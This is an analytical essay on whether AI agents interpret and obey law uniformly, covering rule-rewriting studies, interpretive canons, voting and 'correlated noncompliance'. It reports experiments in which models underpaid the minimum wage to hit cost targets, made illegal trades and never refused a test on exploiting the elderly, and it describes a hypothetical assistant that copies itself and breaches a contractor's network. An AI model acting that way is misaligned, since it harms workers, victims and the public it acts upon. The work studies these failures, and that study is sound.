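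A rule that needs no interpretation is a cleaner test of whether models obey the law. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports an experiment in which the legal minimum wage was 2,320 yuan and the agents' cost target eventually fell to 2,200. Five of eight models then paid less than the minimum. All eight complied in matching runs where the target never fell below the minimum. Differences in interpretation can't explain these violations, so the five models were putting the target ahead of the law.

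When a rule is softly worded, it can still be hard to tell whether a model has misread it or disregarded it. In the purchasing study, Grok and DeepSeek stopped complying when the prompt said the state "recommends" certified suppliers rather than "expects" them, which may be a reasonable reading of the weaker verb. Gemini 3 Flash's response to the small fine is different, because the prompt still said the regulation required certification.

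The evidence suggests that disregard is the larger cause of violations when an instruction conflicts with a clear rule, and that cases such as inferring emotions from emails involve real disagreement about the law. Researchers could check this by giving a model the facts of each LARA job in a separate prompt and asking only whether the act is lawful. A model that answers "lawful" reads the law differently from Aithos. If it answers "unlawful" but commits the act on the job, they could repeat the job with an instruction to check the law before acting. If the model then stops, it had overlooked the rule, but if it states the rule correctly and carries on, it had disregarded it.

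## Attempts to make models read rules alike

Clarifying a rule can help when models interpret it differently, but not when a model understands the rule and disregards it. Legal systems have long used regulations, which agencies issue to make vague statutes precise, and canons of construction, which are rules of thumb that judges use to interpret texts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts both methods for language models.

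He and colleagues tested principles from a constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, rather than statutes. They reworded each of 56 principles as a command, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity". A model then read a real conversation with a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied. The final tests used 5,000 conversations.

### Measuring how much a rule divides its readers

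He and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters that give the answer $y$, which is either "yes" or "no", the entropy is

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

It is 0 when the interpreters are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 interpreters, one dissenter gives 0.41 and four give 0.92.

This measure can't distinguish an interpreter that is sure of its answer from one that is undecided. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, therefore ask each rater both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Under the policy "students cannot use AI for their homework", a rater might answer "no" to both questions about a student who quizzes herself with AI. That rater's score $x$ is 0.5, while a clear "permitted" scores 1 and a clear "prohibited" scores 0. For $\ell$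 raters with an average score of $\bar{x}$, disagreement on the case is

$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores. The sum measures indecision within raters, and $4s^2$ measures differences between them. If every rater is undecided, disagreement is 1 and comes entirely from indecision. If half are sure the policy permits the case and half are sure it doesn't, disagreement is also 1 but comes entirely from differences between raters. Averaging over many cases gives the policy's ambiguity score.

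Dong and colleagues used language models as the raters and compared the results with human judgments of 20 university speech policies. The two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. The scores depend on the chosen cases and raters, so a low ambiguity score doesn't show that a rule is clear in general.

### Rewriting a rule until the interpreters agree

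To simulate a panel of interpreters, He and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, 12 different instructions on how to interpret a rule. One told it to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, for example, and another to serve the rule's purpose. They selected the five rules that divided this panel most and revised each as follows:

1. They collected conversations on which at least four of the 12 interpreters disagreed with the rest.
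2. A smaller model, the refiner, received the rule with three of these conversations and wrote ten revisions.
3. The panel applied each revision to a separate set of up to 100 difficult conversations.
4. The revision with the lowest average entropy became the new rule, and the refiner tried to improve it again.
5. The process ended after ten rounds, or earlier if a round lowered the entropy by less than 0.01.

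In another version, the refiner was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The reward was based 80% on agreement among the interpreters and 20% on similarity to the original wording.

The best revisions reduced entropy on the 5,000 test conversations from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Two of the five rules changed as follows.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
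|---|---|---|---|
| "must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment" | "must not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty, inhuman treatment, or degrading treatment" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "must minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "must prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

A conversation's entropy is at least 0.41 if even one interpreter dissents, so an average of 0.016 means that the interpreters disagreed on at most 4% of the conversations. They had disagreed on at least a third under the original wording of that rule.

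Some of this agreement probably comes from a change in what the rule requires. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader could say it violates the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would say it doesn't. Neither would say it promotes torture, so the revised rule is clearer, but a chatbot can now comply without opposing torture. He et al. acknowledge a shift in meaning, though their discussion swaps the original and revised versions.

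Entropy also doesn't show which answer the interpreters agree on. The soup recipe doesn't prioritize reducing long-term risks either, and a panel that unanimously judged it a violation would have an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

In another revision, the untrained refiner changed the rule on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". It is easy to check whether a reply contains a song, but six of seven human reviewers said the rule's meaning had changed substantially, and the seventh was unsure. Only one of the untrained refiner's five revisions was acceptable to a majority of reviewers, compared with all five from a refiner trained on all the rules together. The paper later appeared in a journal issue on law and AI. In their introduction to that issue, *At the boundary*, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) ask how to refine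 rules without "resorting to merely consistency".

Rewriting rules also has limited use for agents that must obey existing law. A city council can amend its ordinance to say that "vehicle" includes cargo bicycles, but a deployer who writes that into a prompt is only interpreting the ordinance. Legislators may have chosen a vague word deliberately, to reach a compromise or to let the law adapt.

### Telling models how to interpret

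Canons leave the rule's text unchanged, so an agent could use them on a real statute. He et al. tested them on five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When the models had no instruction on how to interpret the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. He et al. then tested each of the 12 interpretive instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, giving all the models the same instruction each time.

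| Rule | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest entropy with an instruction | Highest entropy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality and protection against discrimination | 0.81 | 0.55 (a list excludes what it omits) | 0.79 (keep to the plain words) |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (serve the purpose) | 0.55 (a list excludes what it omits) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (make the parts compatible) | 0.57 (a word keeps one meaning throughout) |
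| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (every word adds something) | 0.71 (do not stretch the rule to cases it omits) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (a list excludes what it omits) | 0.67 (do not stretch the rule to cases it omits) |

The most effective instruction overall, to assume that every word adds something, reduced average entropy across the five rules from 0.67 to 0.52. This was a much smaller improvement than from rewriting, though the rules and panels were different. No instruction was best for every rule, and the one that helped most with the rule on equality helped least with the rule on assumptions about the user.

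Allowing fewer methods of interpretation can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. If three methods give "yes", "yes" and "no", the entropy is 0.92, and removing one of the "yes" methods raises it to 1. The two small increases in the table are within the margin of error, but they at least show that a canon doesn't reliably help.

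Instructing models to follow a rule's plain words (textualism) reduced average entropy to 0.58, and instructing them to serve its purpose (purposivism) reduced it to 0.59. If one developer chose textualism and another chose purposivism, each developer's agents might become more uniform but differ more from the other's. All five models tended towards broad readings by default, so omitting the instruction is not neutral either.

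### Longer definitions and longer lists

Drafters can also try to settle difficult cases in advance. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents containing exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. With the short definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.4 with the long one.

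That is the largest reduction in the study, and some others were less than twofold. The long documents also narrowed the categories, for instance by excluding fiction with no real target. In one set of results, only 16 conversations still counted as harassment, which left the models fewer positive cases to disagree about.

When models disagree, Berlin and Swanda look for the gap in the text that caused the disagreement rather than taking a vote, and a person decides how to fill the gap. They use models from different companies because related models share biases and could agree even when the text is unclear.

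Models can read even a clear rule differently when it appears in a long list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from He's group, tested this with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. All six models tended to be more lenient when they judged a rule within the full list.

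The verdict on the whole list contradicted the verdicts on its individual rules in about 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase would occur even if models were no more lenient with longer lists. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 2% of separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false report 68% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{57}$), and a correct verdict on the full list would contradict it. However, separate tests on each rule confirmed the leniency for most of the 57. An agent that applies a provision correctly by itself may therefore excuse a violation when the prompt contains a whole legal code.

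Liao and colleagues reduced one model's inconsistency from 71% to 38% by training it to reach the same verdicts when given the whole list of rules as it had when given single rules. They note that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Training in either direction would make the model more consistent without showing which verdict was correct. Rewriting the list also helped, and the two best rewrites added explicit priorities among the rules.

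### Votes, standard wordings and official readings

A deployer who cannot retrain a model or amend a law has cheaper options. The simplest is to ask the same question several times and use the most common answer. If single calls return one answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that a vote of 21 returns it is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{21} \binom{21}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{21-k} \approx 0.97$$

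Majority voting favors a model's more common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a court has held that a cargo bicycle is a vehicle, but a model answers "not a vehicle" in 70% of calls. Of 1,000 agents that each make one call, about 300 would get the permit by luck. If each agent used the majority answer from 21 calls, only about 26 would.

Voting removes much of the variation due to chance. If the calls are spread out, this includes the variation that server load causes at temperature zero. Voting doesn't remove the effects of wording and can make them larger. If one product's wording produces "yes" in 70% of calls and another's produces it in 30%, voting widens the gap from 40 percentage points to about 95. A vote among different models can correct errors they don't share, but the models' errors overlapped heavily in the test on Colombian law.

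A company could reduce inconsistency between prompts by requiring all its agents to use one approved question about coverage, so that no team accidentally uses a negated version. The model may still answer the same question differently from call to call, and users will still word the facts differently. The choice of question also matters more once everybody uses it. If the standard question made every instance approve all claims, as the plain yes/no question did with Llama-1B-Inst, the answers would be consistent but useless for telling valid claims from invalid ones.

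The deployer can also put the official reading in the prompt. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* gives some idea of how shared text affects agreement. A panel of models answered 169 radiology questions with and without the same retrieved evidence. The evidence reduced mean entropy from 0.50 to 0.40, but disagreement increased on 31 questions. According to the study, lower entropy shows coordination among models, which is different from correctness.

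Unlike ordinary evidence, a court's holding settles what the law requires, at least until a higher court changes it. A holding would have corrected the chatbots' narrow definition of "physically restrained", for example. But the deployer must find the right decision, state it accurately and replace it when the law changes, because every instance will repeat an outdated holding. The model must also apply the law it is given, which GPT-4.1 failed to do with Wyoming's choice-of-law rule. Many new questions have no official reading, and agents may differ most on these.

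### Who chooses the shared reading

| Device | Variation it can reduce | What determines the shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Chance differences between identical calls | The model's most common answer |
| Standard wording | Differences between phrasings | The person who writes the question |
| Canon in the prompt | Differences in interpretive method | The person who chooses the canon |
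| Rewritten rule | Disagreement about the text | The person who approves the revision |
| Official reading in the prompt | Disagreement on points already decided | The court or agency |

Only the official reading bases the answer on the interpretation of someone with legal authority, unless a legislature or agency rewrites the rule. The other methods can replace scattered mistakes with one mistake that every instance makes. They are still worthwhile when the model's usual answer is right, or when treating people differently would itself be unfair.

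The developer influences how the model reads before a deployer makes any of these choices. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that a developer's choices about training and hidden instructions shape what all its users learn about the meaning of a text. They worry less about random errors than about distortions that favor the developer. OpenAI's o3-mini refused when they asked it for legislation that could serve as a template for a law targeting companies like OpenAI, but it answered the same question about Anthropic. xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction and removed it.

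Neither example shows a developer changing how a model interprets a statute, and a single refusal is weak evidence of a motive. But the argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. Curl and colleagues point out that developers deliberately train models to answer differently from ordinary speakers, partly with text written by a small group of workers or by other models. Every test of stability could miss a bias from such training, because the bias would push each answer in the same direction.

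Curl and colleagues argue that language models differ from the clerks and dictionaries judges already rely on. They point out that judges choose and supervise their own clerks, that a biased clerk affects only one judge's cases, and that a dictionary can't apply a definition to the facts of a case.

### Explained principles instead of detailed rules

While these researchers were making rules more detailed, Anthropic and OpenAI moved toward relying more on models' judgment. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says that rules are predictable but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly". Anthropic prefers judgment that can adapt to new situations, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. *Governing AI through character* notes that the constitution addresses Claude directly and gives reasons for its priorities.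 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes its guidance around five values and drops many detailed style instructions, because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how either change affects uniformity. The closest evidence is a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues, cited by Dong and colleagues, in which different executors of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Those constitutions were principles that researchers had reconstructed from people's preferences, so the figure may not apply to either company's document. It also doesn't show how often instances of one model would agree.

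*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges gradually resolve a rule's ambiguities by applying it to new cases and following earlier decisions. One instance of a language model normally does not affect the next instance's decisions, so any uniformity in their judgment has to come from shared training and prompts. Giving models principles with explanations could therefore make different companies' models differ more while leaving instances of each model as uniform as before. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on detailed rules and another on the reasons behind them, then giving many instances of each the same unsettled legal questions.

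## How much uniformity correlated noncompliance needs

The argument that a model's instances could break a law together has four steps:

1. All instances of a model share an AI policy.
2. When a law is doubtful, that policy yields one reading of it.
3. The reading departs from the official one.
4. Instances act on the reading before anyone corrects it.

Instances of a model share a policy because they run on the same weights. They will very likely depart from the official reading of some rule, because they meet many rules whose meaning is unclear. Suppose a model interprets 50 such rules, and each of its readings has an 80% chance of being upheld in court, independently of the others. On average, ten readings will fail, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 70,000. How long instances act on a failed reading depends mostly on courts, regulators and developers. If agents make 10,000 decisions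 a day based on a reading that a court rejects after a year, they will have made 3.65 million decisions based on a mistaken reading.

A shared habit of putting the task ahead of the law, like the one in the EU law tests, could spread violations as widely as misreading the law could, so the argument doesn't depend on misreading.

The claim that a policy yields one reading is the easiest to attack, because models change their answers when someone repeats a question, rewords it or reverses the order of the arguments. A critic can object that such inconsistent instances could never all break the law in the same way at the same time.

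### What chance variation removes

Suppose each of $N$ instances has a probability $p$ of violating the law. To find how much the violating share varies, we add the variance of each instance's choice to the covariance of every pair. Each choice contributes $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $\rho p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, here the correlation between any two instances' choices. Dividing the sum by $N^2$ gives

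$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{violating share}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{N}$$

If $p = 0.3$ and a million instances choose independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation of the share is $\sqrt{0.21/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.00046. The model produces about 300,000 violations, give or take 460.

The critic is right that such instances will practically never all violate the law. But if they vary only by chance, there will still almost certainly be about 300,000 violations. The second step of the argument can therefore be weaker, claiming only that the policy makes an unlawful reading common. The name "correlated noncompliance" is slightly misleading here, because the violations share a cause but are statistically uncorrelated.

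Models can also be more consistent than the objection implies. Claude 3.5 named the same winner in all 20 calls on 89% of the split appeals, which suggests that $p$ is often close to 0 or 1 when the prompt is fixed. An average violation rate of 30% over many laws may therefore include some laws that nearly every instance breaks and others that nearly every instance obeys.

### One deployer's prompt

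Once a deployer has fixed the prompt, each instance samples its output separately, so the instances' choices are roughly independent given the violation rate that prompt produces. The correlation comes from uncertainty about that rate. A deployer's instances all share instructions, and usually temperature, tools and documents, so anything in these that raises the violation rate raises it for every instance, while another deployer's instructions may lower it.

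The insider-trading test by Henselmans and Prinzhorn allows a rough estimate of $\rho$. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 77.3%, 53.0%, 43.0% or 88.3% of trials, depending on the company's name. The average is 65.4%, so a single decision at a company picked at random has a variance of 0.654 × 0.346, or about 0.226. The four rates have a variance of 0.033 around their average. The intraclass correlation is the part of the total variance that lies between companies:

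$$\rho = \frac{0.033}{0.226} \approx 0.15$$

This estimate is imprecise because the test used only four names and one model. Treating the names as a sample of all possible company names raises it to about 0.18, with a very wide margin of error. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* also argues that the test measured conduct under a clear rule that Llama understood. The correlation could be quite different for interpretations of an ambiguous statute. A model that approved every insurance claim under one company's wording and refused every claim under another's would have a $\rho$ of 1.

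The table applies the estimate of 0.15 to a million instances with an average violation rate of 30%. It assumes that different deployers' rates are independent.

| How the million instances are divided | Expected violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every instance chooses independently | 300,000 | 460 |
| 1,000 deployers with 1,000 instances each | 300,000 | 5,600 |
| One deployer has half, and deployers with 1,000 instances each have the rest | 300,000 | 89,000 |
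| One deployer has them all | 300,000 | 177,000 |
| One deployer has them all, and they always act alike ($\rho = 1$) | 300,000 | 458,000 |

A modest correlation makes total noncompliance very unpredictable in a single large deployment, but has little effect on the total across a market of many small ones. The market total is steady because firms with high noncompliance rates offset firms with low ones, but customers of the high-rate firms still face those high rates.

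The spread doesn't change the expected number of violations, so it affects expected harm only where harm rises faster than the number of violations. For example, a court might handle a thousand unlawful filings but stop functioning at a hundred thousand. If harm grows with the square of the violating share, expected harm is $p^2$ plus the variance of that share. Expected harm is then 0.09 when instances choose independently, 0.12 for one deployer with a $\rho$ of 0.15, and 0.30 when $\rho$ is 1.

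Insurers face a similar problem. Lawfare's workshop proceedings point out that liability can make insured AI companies safer only if insurers price the risks accurately or help to reduce them. An insurer that covers many firms relies on their losses averaging out, but the losses won't average out if a court rejects a reading of the law that all the firms' agents share.

### Whether other models err differently

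Deployers could use different models, which would make agents less uniform if the models' errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far from independent they are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task much like the contract test by Zhang and colleagues. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models and used the average, 0.391, to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

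$$\frac{9}{1+(9-1)\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The denominator is the bracketed term from the variance formula, with nine models in place of $N$ instances. By the same calculation, if $\rho$ is 0.15, a million instances under one deployer's prompt vary about as much as seven independent decision-makers.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those unanimous answers matched the key, compared with the 99.99% Kohli would expect from independent voters. A regulator who took nine models' agreement as near proof of a reading would be wrong about one time in eleven on items like these. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible minority readings. Kohli's corresponding figure for people on the same material was 5.8 votes, so people's errors also overlapped, but much less.

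*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is loose. A surprising event would also cause any group of forecasters to err in the same direction.

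*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated what such overlap does to job applicants. Each firm ranked the same real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere ($0.75^{20}$). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and ranking, 75% would get none. Random ranking is an extreme baseline, because 20 careful recruiters would also agree about some weak applicants. A policyholder could be in the same position as an applicant with no interviews if every insurer's agent read a standard clause against them.

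Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can reduce welfare even if the algorithm beats every alternative each decision-maker has, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends the point to legal institutions that share a tool for risk assessment or sentencing. It compares the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road that looks faster to each driver can slow everyone down once they all use it.

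The case against monoculture is weaker than its critics often suggest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical assessment, doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. It accepts that using a variety of algorithms yields better information, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. That condition was not met in the choice-of-law experiment, where GPT-5 was right every time and GPT-4.1 half the time, so giving GPT-4.1 half of the cases for the sake of variety would only have added errors. Variety is worth more when a rule's meaning is in doubt, because nobody yet knows which model reads it better and conflicting results show lawyers that the question is open.

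Variety need not reduce accuracy, since many tasks allow a range of equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions about individual people (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). But deployers may have to create that variety themselves. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues (2026) in which players did better by choosing differently from one another. Human players learned to do this, but the language models' choices remained as similar as before.

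### Doubtful questions that look settled

Conflicting results help only if somebody notices them. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that models close open questions prematurely. They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would ordinarily argue over it. People and institutions do this too, but a court gives reasons that a losing party can challenge on appeal. A model answers far more questions than a court, and its users often take the answer as final.

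Gur-Arieh and colleagues think disagreement can show that several positions are reasonable. They suggest that unanimity "might be more troubling", because it would create the illusion of a single correct reading. Their view is almost the opposite of that of He and colleagues, who revised rules until a panel of interpreters agreed.

If they are right, ambiguity collapse both produces the shared reading and delays its correction. A vendor whose agent reports that a cargo bicycle needs no permit has no reason to ask a lawyer. The vendor also can't tell from the answer's tone whether it is correct. Among the 15 models in the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, those whose written answers were more on topic tended to be less correct (rank correlation −0.46).

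Gur-Arieh and colleagues give examples rather than measurements, so how often models do this is unknown. In one example, ChatGPT answered the question about the trampoline in *Snell* with a plain "yes", though Bard had left it open.

An agent can sometimes act lawfully without settling what a word means. If it is unsure whether a cargo bicycle is a vehicle, it can apply for the permit anyway, and the worst outcome is an unnecessary fee. This works when one reading is stricter than the other, but not when the readings impose opposite duties, such as requiring a company to delete a record and requiring it to keep that record. If every agent took the cautious course, the strict reading could become normal practice without any court adopting it.

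Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person when the verdicts conflict. An agent could test its reading of a statute the same way. The check would catch readings that depend on phrasing, but it would miss a misreading that stays the same under every paraphrase.

### Three patterns of violation

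Correlated noncompliance can take at least three forms, and a test designed for one may miss another.

| Pattern | Violations among a million instances | How to detect it | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instances violate | Close to a million whenever the situation arises | One test of that situation, checked against the official reading | Change the model or the shared prompt once |
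| A steady share violates | About 300,000 if the rate is 30% | Repeated tests, or a random sample of records | Lower the rate, then measure it again |
| A common trigger sets many off | Few until the trigger appears, then a surge | Monitoring across many deployers | Pause the agents, then remove the trigger or their response to it |

When all instances violate the law, comparing them doesn't reveal the violation, because they agree. Someone has to know what the law requires and test the right situation. For example, Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law: how should organisations respond?* reports that no model ever refused LARA's test on exploiting the elderly. Finding one violation of this kind identifies the cause of all of them. A developer can then correct every future decision with one update, though past decisions still need remedies.

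Noncompliance is harder to prove when an agent breaks the law in a steady share of runs rather than in all of them. If the rate is 30%, a single test misses the problem 70% of the time, and a tester needs nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation. An investigator who reruns the agent after a complaint will usually see it behave lawfully and may dismiss the complaint as a fluke. To confirm reliably that an update has cut the rate from 30% to 20%, a developer needs roughly 300 runs before the update and 300 after it, preferably with deployers' real prompts.

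The same share of violations is also distributed differently among firms when agents make the decisions instead of people. If 30% of clerks misread a rule, each clerk keeps to one reading, and each firm employs one clerk, then 70% of firms never break the rule. If every firm instead uses an agent that violates the rule 30% of the time, a firm that makes 20 decisions under the rule has a 99.9% chance of at least one violation.

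Average compliance can be high even when a shared trigger causes many instances to break the law at once. Suppose that on one day in a hundred something leads 30% of a million instances to break a law, and on other days only 0.1% do. An audit of the whole period would find 99.6% compliance, despite 300,000 violations on the bad day. The correlation between two instances on the same day would be about 0.22, higher than the estimate from company names.

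*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt, edge case or new situation can set off every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement can then look like reliability. The trigger could be a new statute or a tight deadline that many firms face at once. This can happen without any contact between the agents, unlike conformity, where agents influence one another as they interact.

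Each deployer sees only its own agents, so a market-wide surge in noncompliance may look to each of them like a brief, isolated problem. The model's provider is better placed to notice the surge. A regulator could also notice it if deployers reported incidents promptly, but according to the Lawfare proceedings, monitoring AI systems' compliance can be costly or even unfeasible.

How long a shared error lasts depends partly on feedback. In the freight market simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, agents made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether they kept doing so depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. Legal feedback arrives much more slowly than price feedback, and a violation that nobody notices produces no feedback.

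### One violator or a million

A regulator who finds a million violations must also decide how many violators there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that offers to speed up a slow internet connection. When the user agrees, it makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and one or more of them connect the house through a defense contractor's network. Nobody can establish which of them did it, or whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

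Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each act to a responsible person, while "thick" identity separates AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose behavior it should change. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one.

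*The Pando Problem* questions whether there is a single right way to count individuals. Pando is a grove of genetically identical aspens that grow from shared roots. Each trunk looks like a separate tree, and a cutting planted elsewhere would have the same genes but would not clearly be part of the grove.

Agents' goals are a poor guide to whether their noncompliance is correlated. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent may have opposite goals but run on the same model and misread the same housing statute. One misreading would then explain both violations, and one correction would fix both. A court deciding compensation would count the unlawful acts, but a developer looking for the cause would do better to count the distinct models and prompts involved.

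Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. They expect the agents to take precautions against liability, because an A-corp could hold property and be sued, which would give its agents something to lose. The threat of liability could deter an agent that would otherwise knowingly break a rule. It would do much less to prevent violations that come from a shared misreading of the law, because an agent that is confident its act is lawful doesn't expect to be liable. A judgment against one A-corp would warn the others only if their agents learned of it and recognized that they read the law the same way.
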